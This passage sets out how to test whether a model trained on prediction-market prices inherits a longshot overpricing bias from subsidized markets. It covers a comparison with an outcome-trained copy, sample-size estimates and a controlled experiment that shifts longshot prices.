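If the price-trained model gives a set of events an average probability of 3% and only 1% of them happen, it is overestimating longshots. If this occurs only on questions from subsidized markets, subsidies are a possible cause. Another is that exchanges and sponsors may choose to subsidize popular topics, on which unusually optimistic traders push prices up. The outcome-trained copy helps show whether those questions are simply harder to forecast.

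For events with a 1% chance, it would take about 390 independent questions from each kind of market to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point difference in error between them. Detecting a half-point difference would take about 6,200 from each.

Comparing the two models with each other takes much less data, because the outcomes cancel out of the difference between their average errors when both answer the same questions. Developers can therefore see immediately whether the price-trained model gives higher probabilities on subsidized questions. They need outcomes only to find out which model is right. They should choose the questions without using either model's forecasts, for example by taking those to which the untrained model gives a probability below 5%.

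A controlled experiment would separate the effect of the labels from the choice of topics. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same questions and prices, except that one copy would see every longshot price raised by 2 points in a few randomly chosen subjects. If that copy later gives higher probabilities than the other copy on new longshots in those subjects, it has learned the added error. The size of the difference would show how much of a repeated pricing error passes into a model's forecasts.
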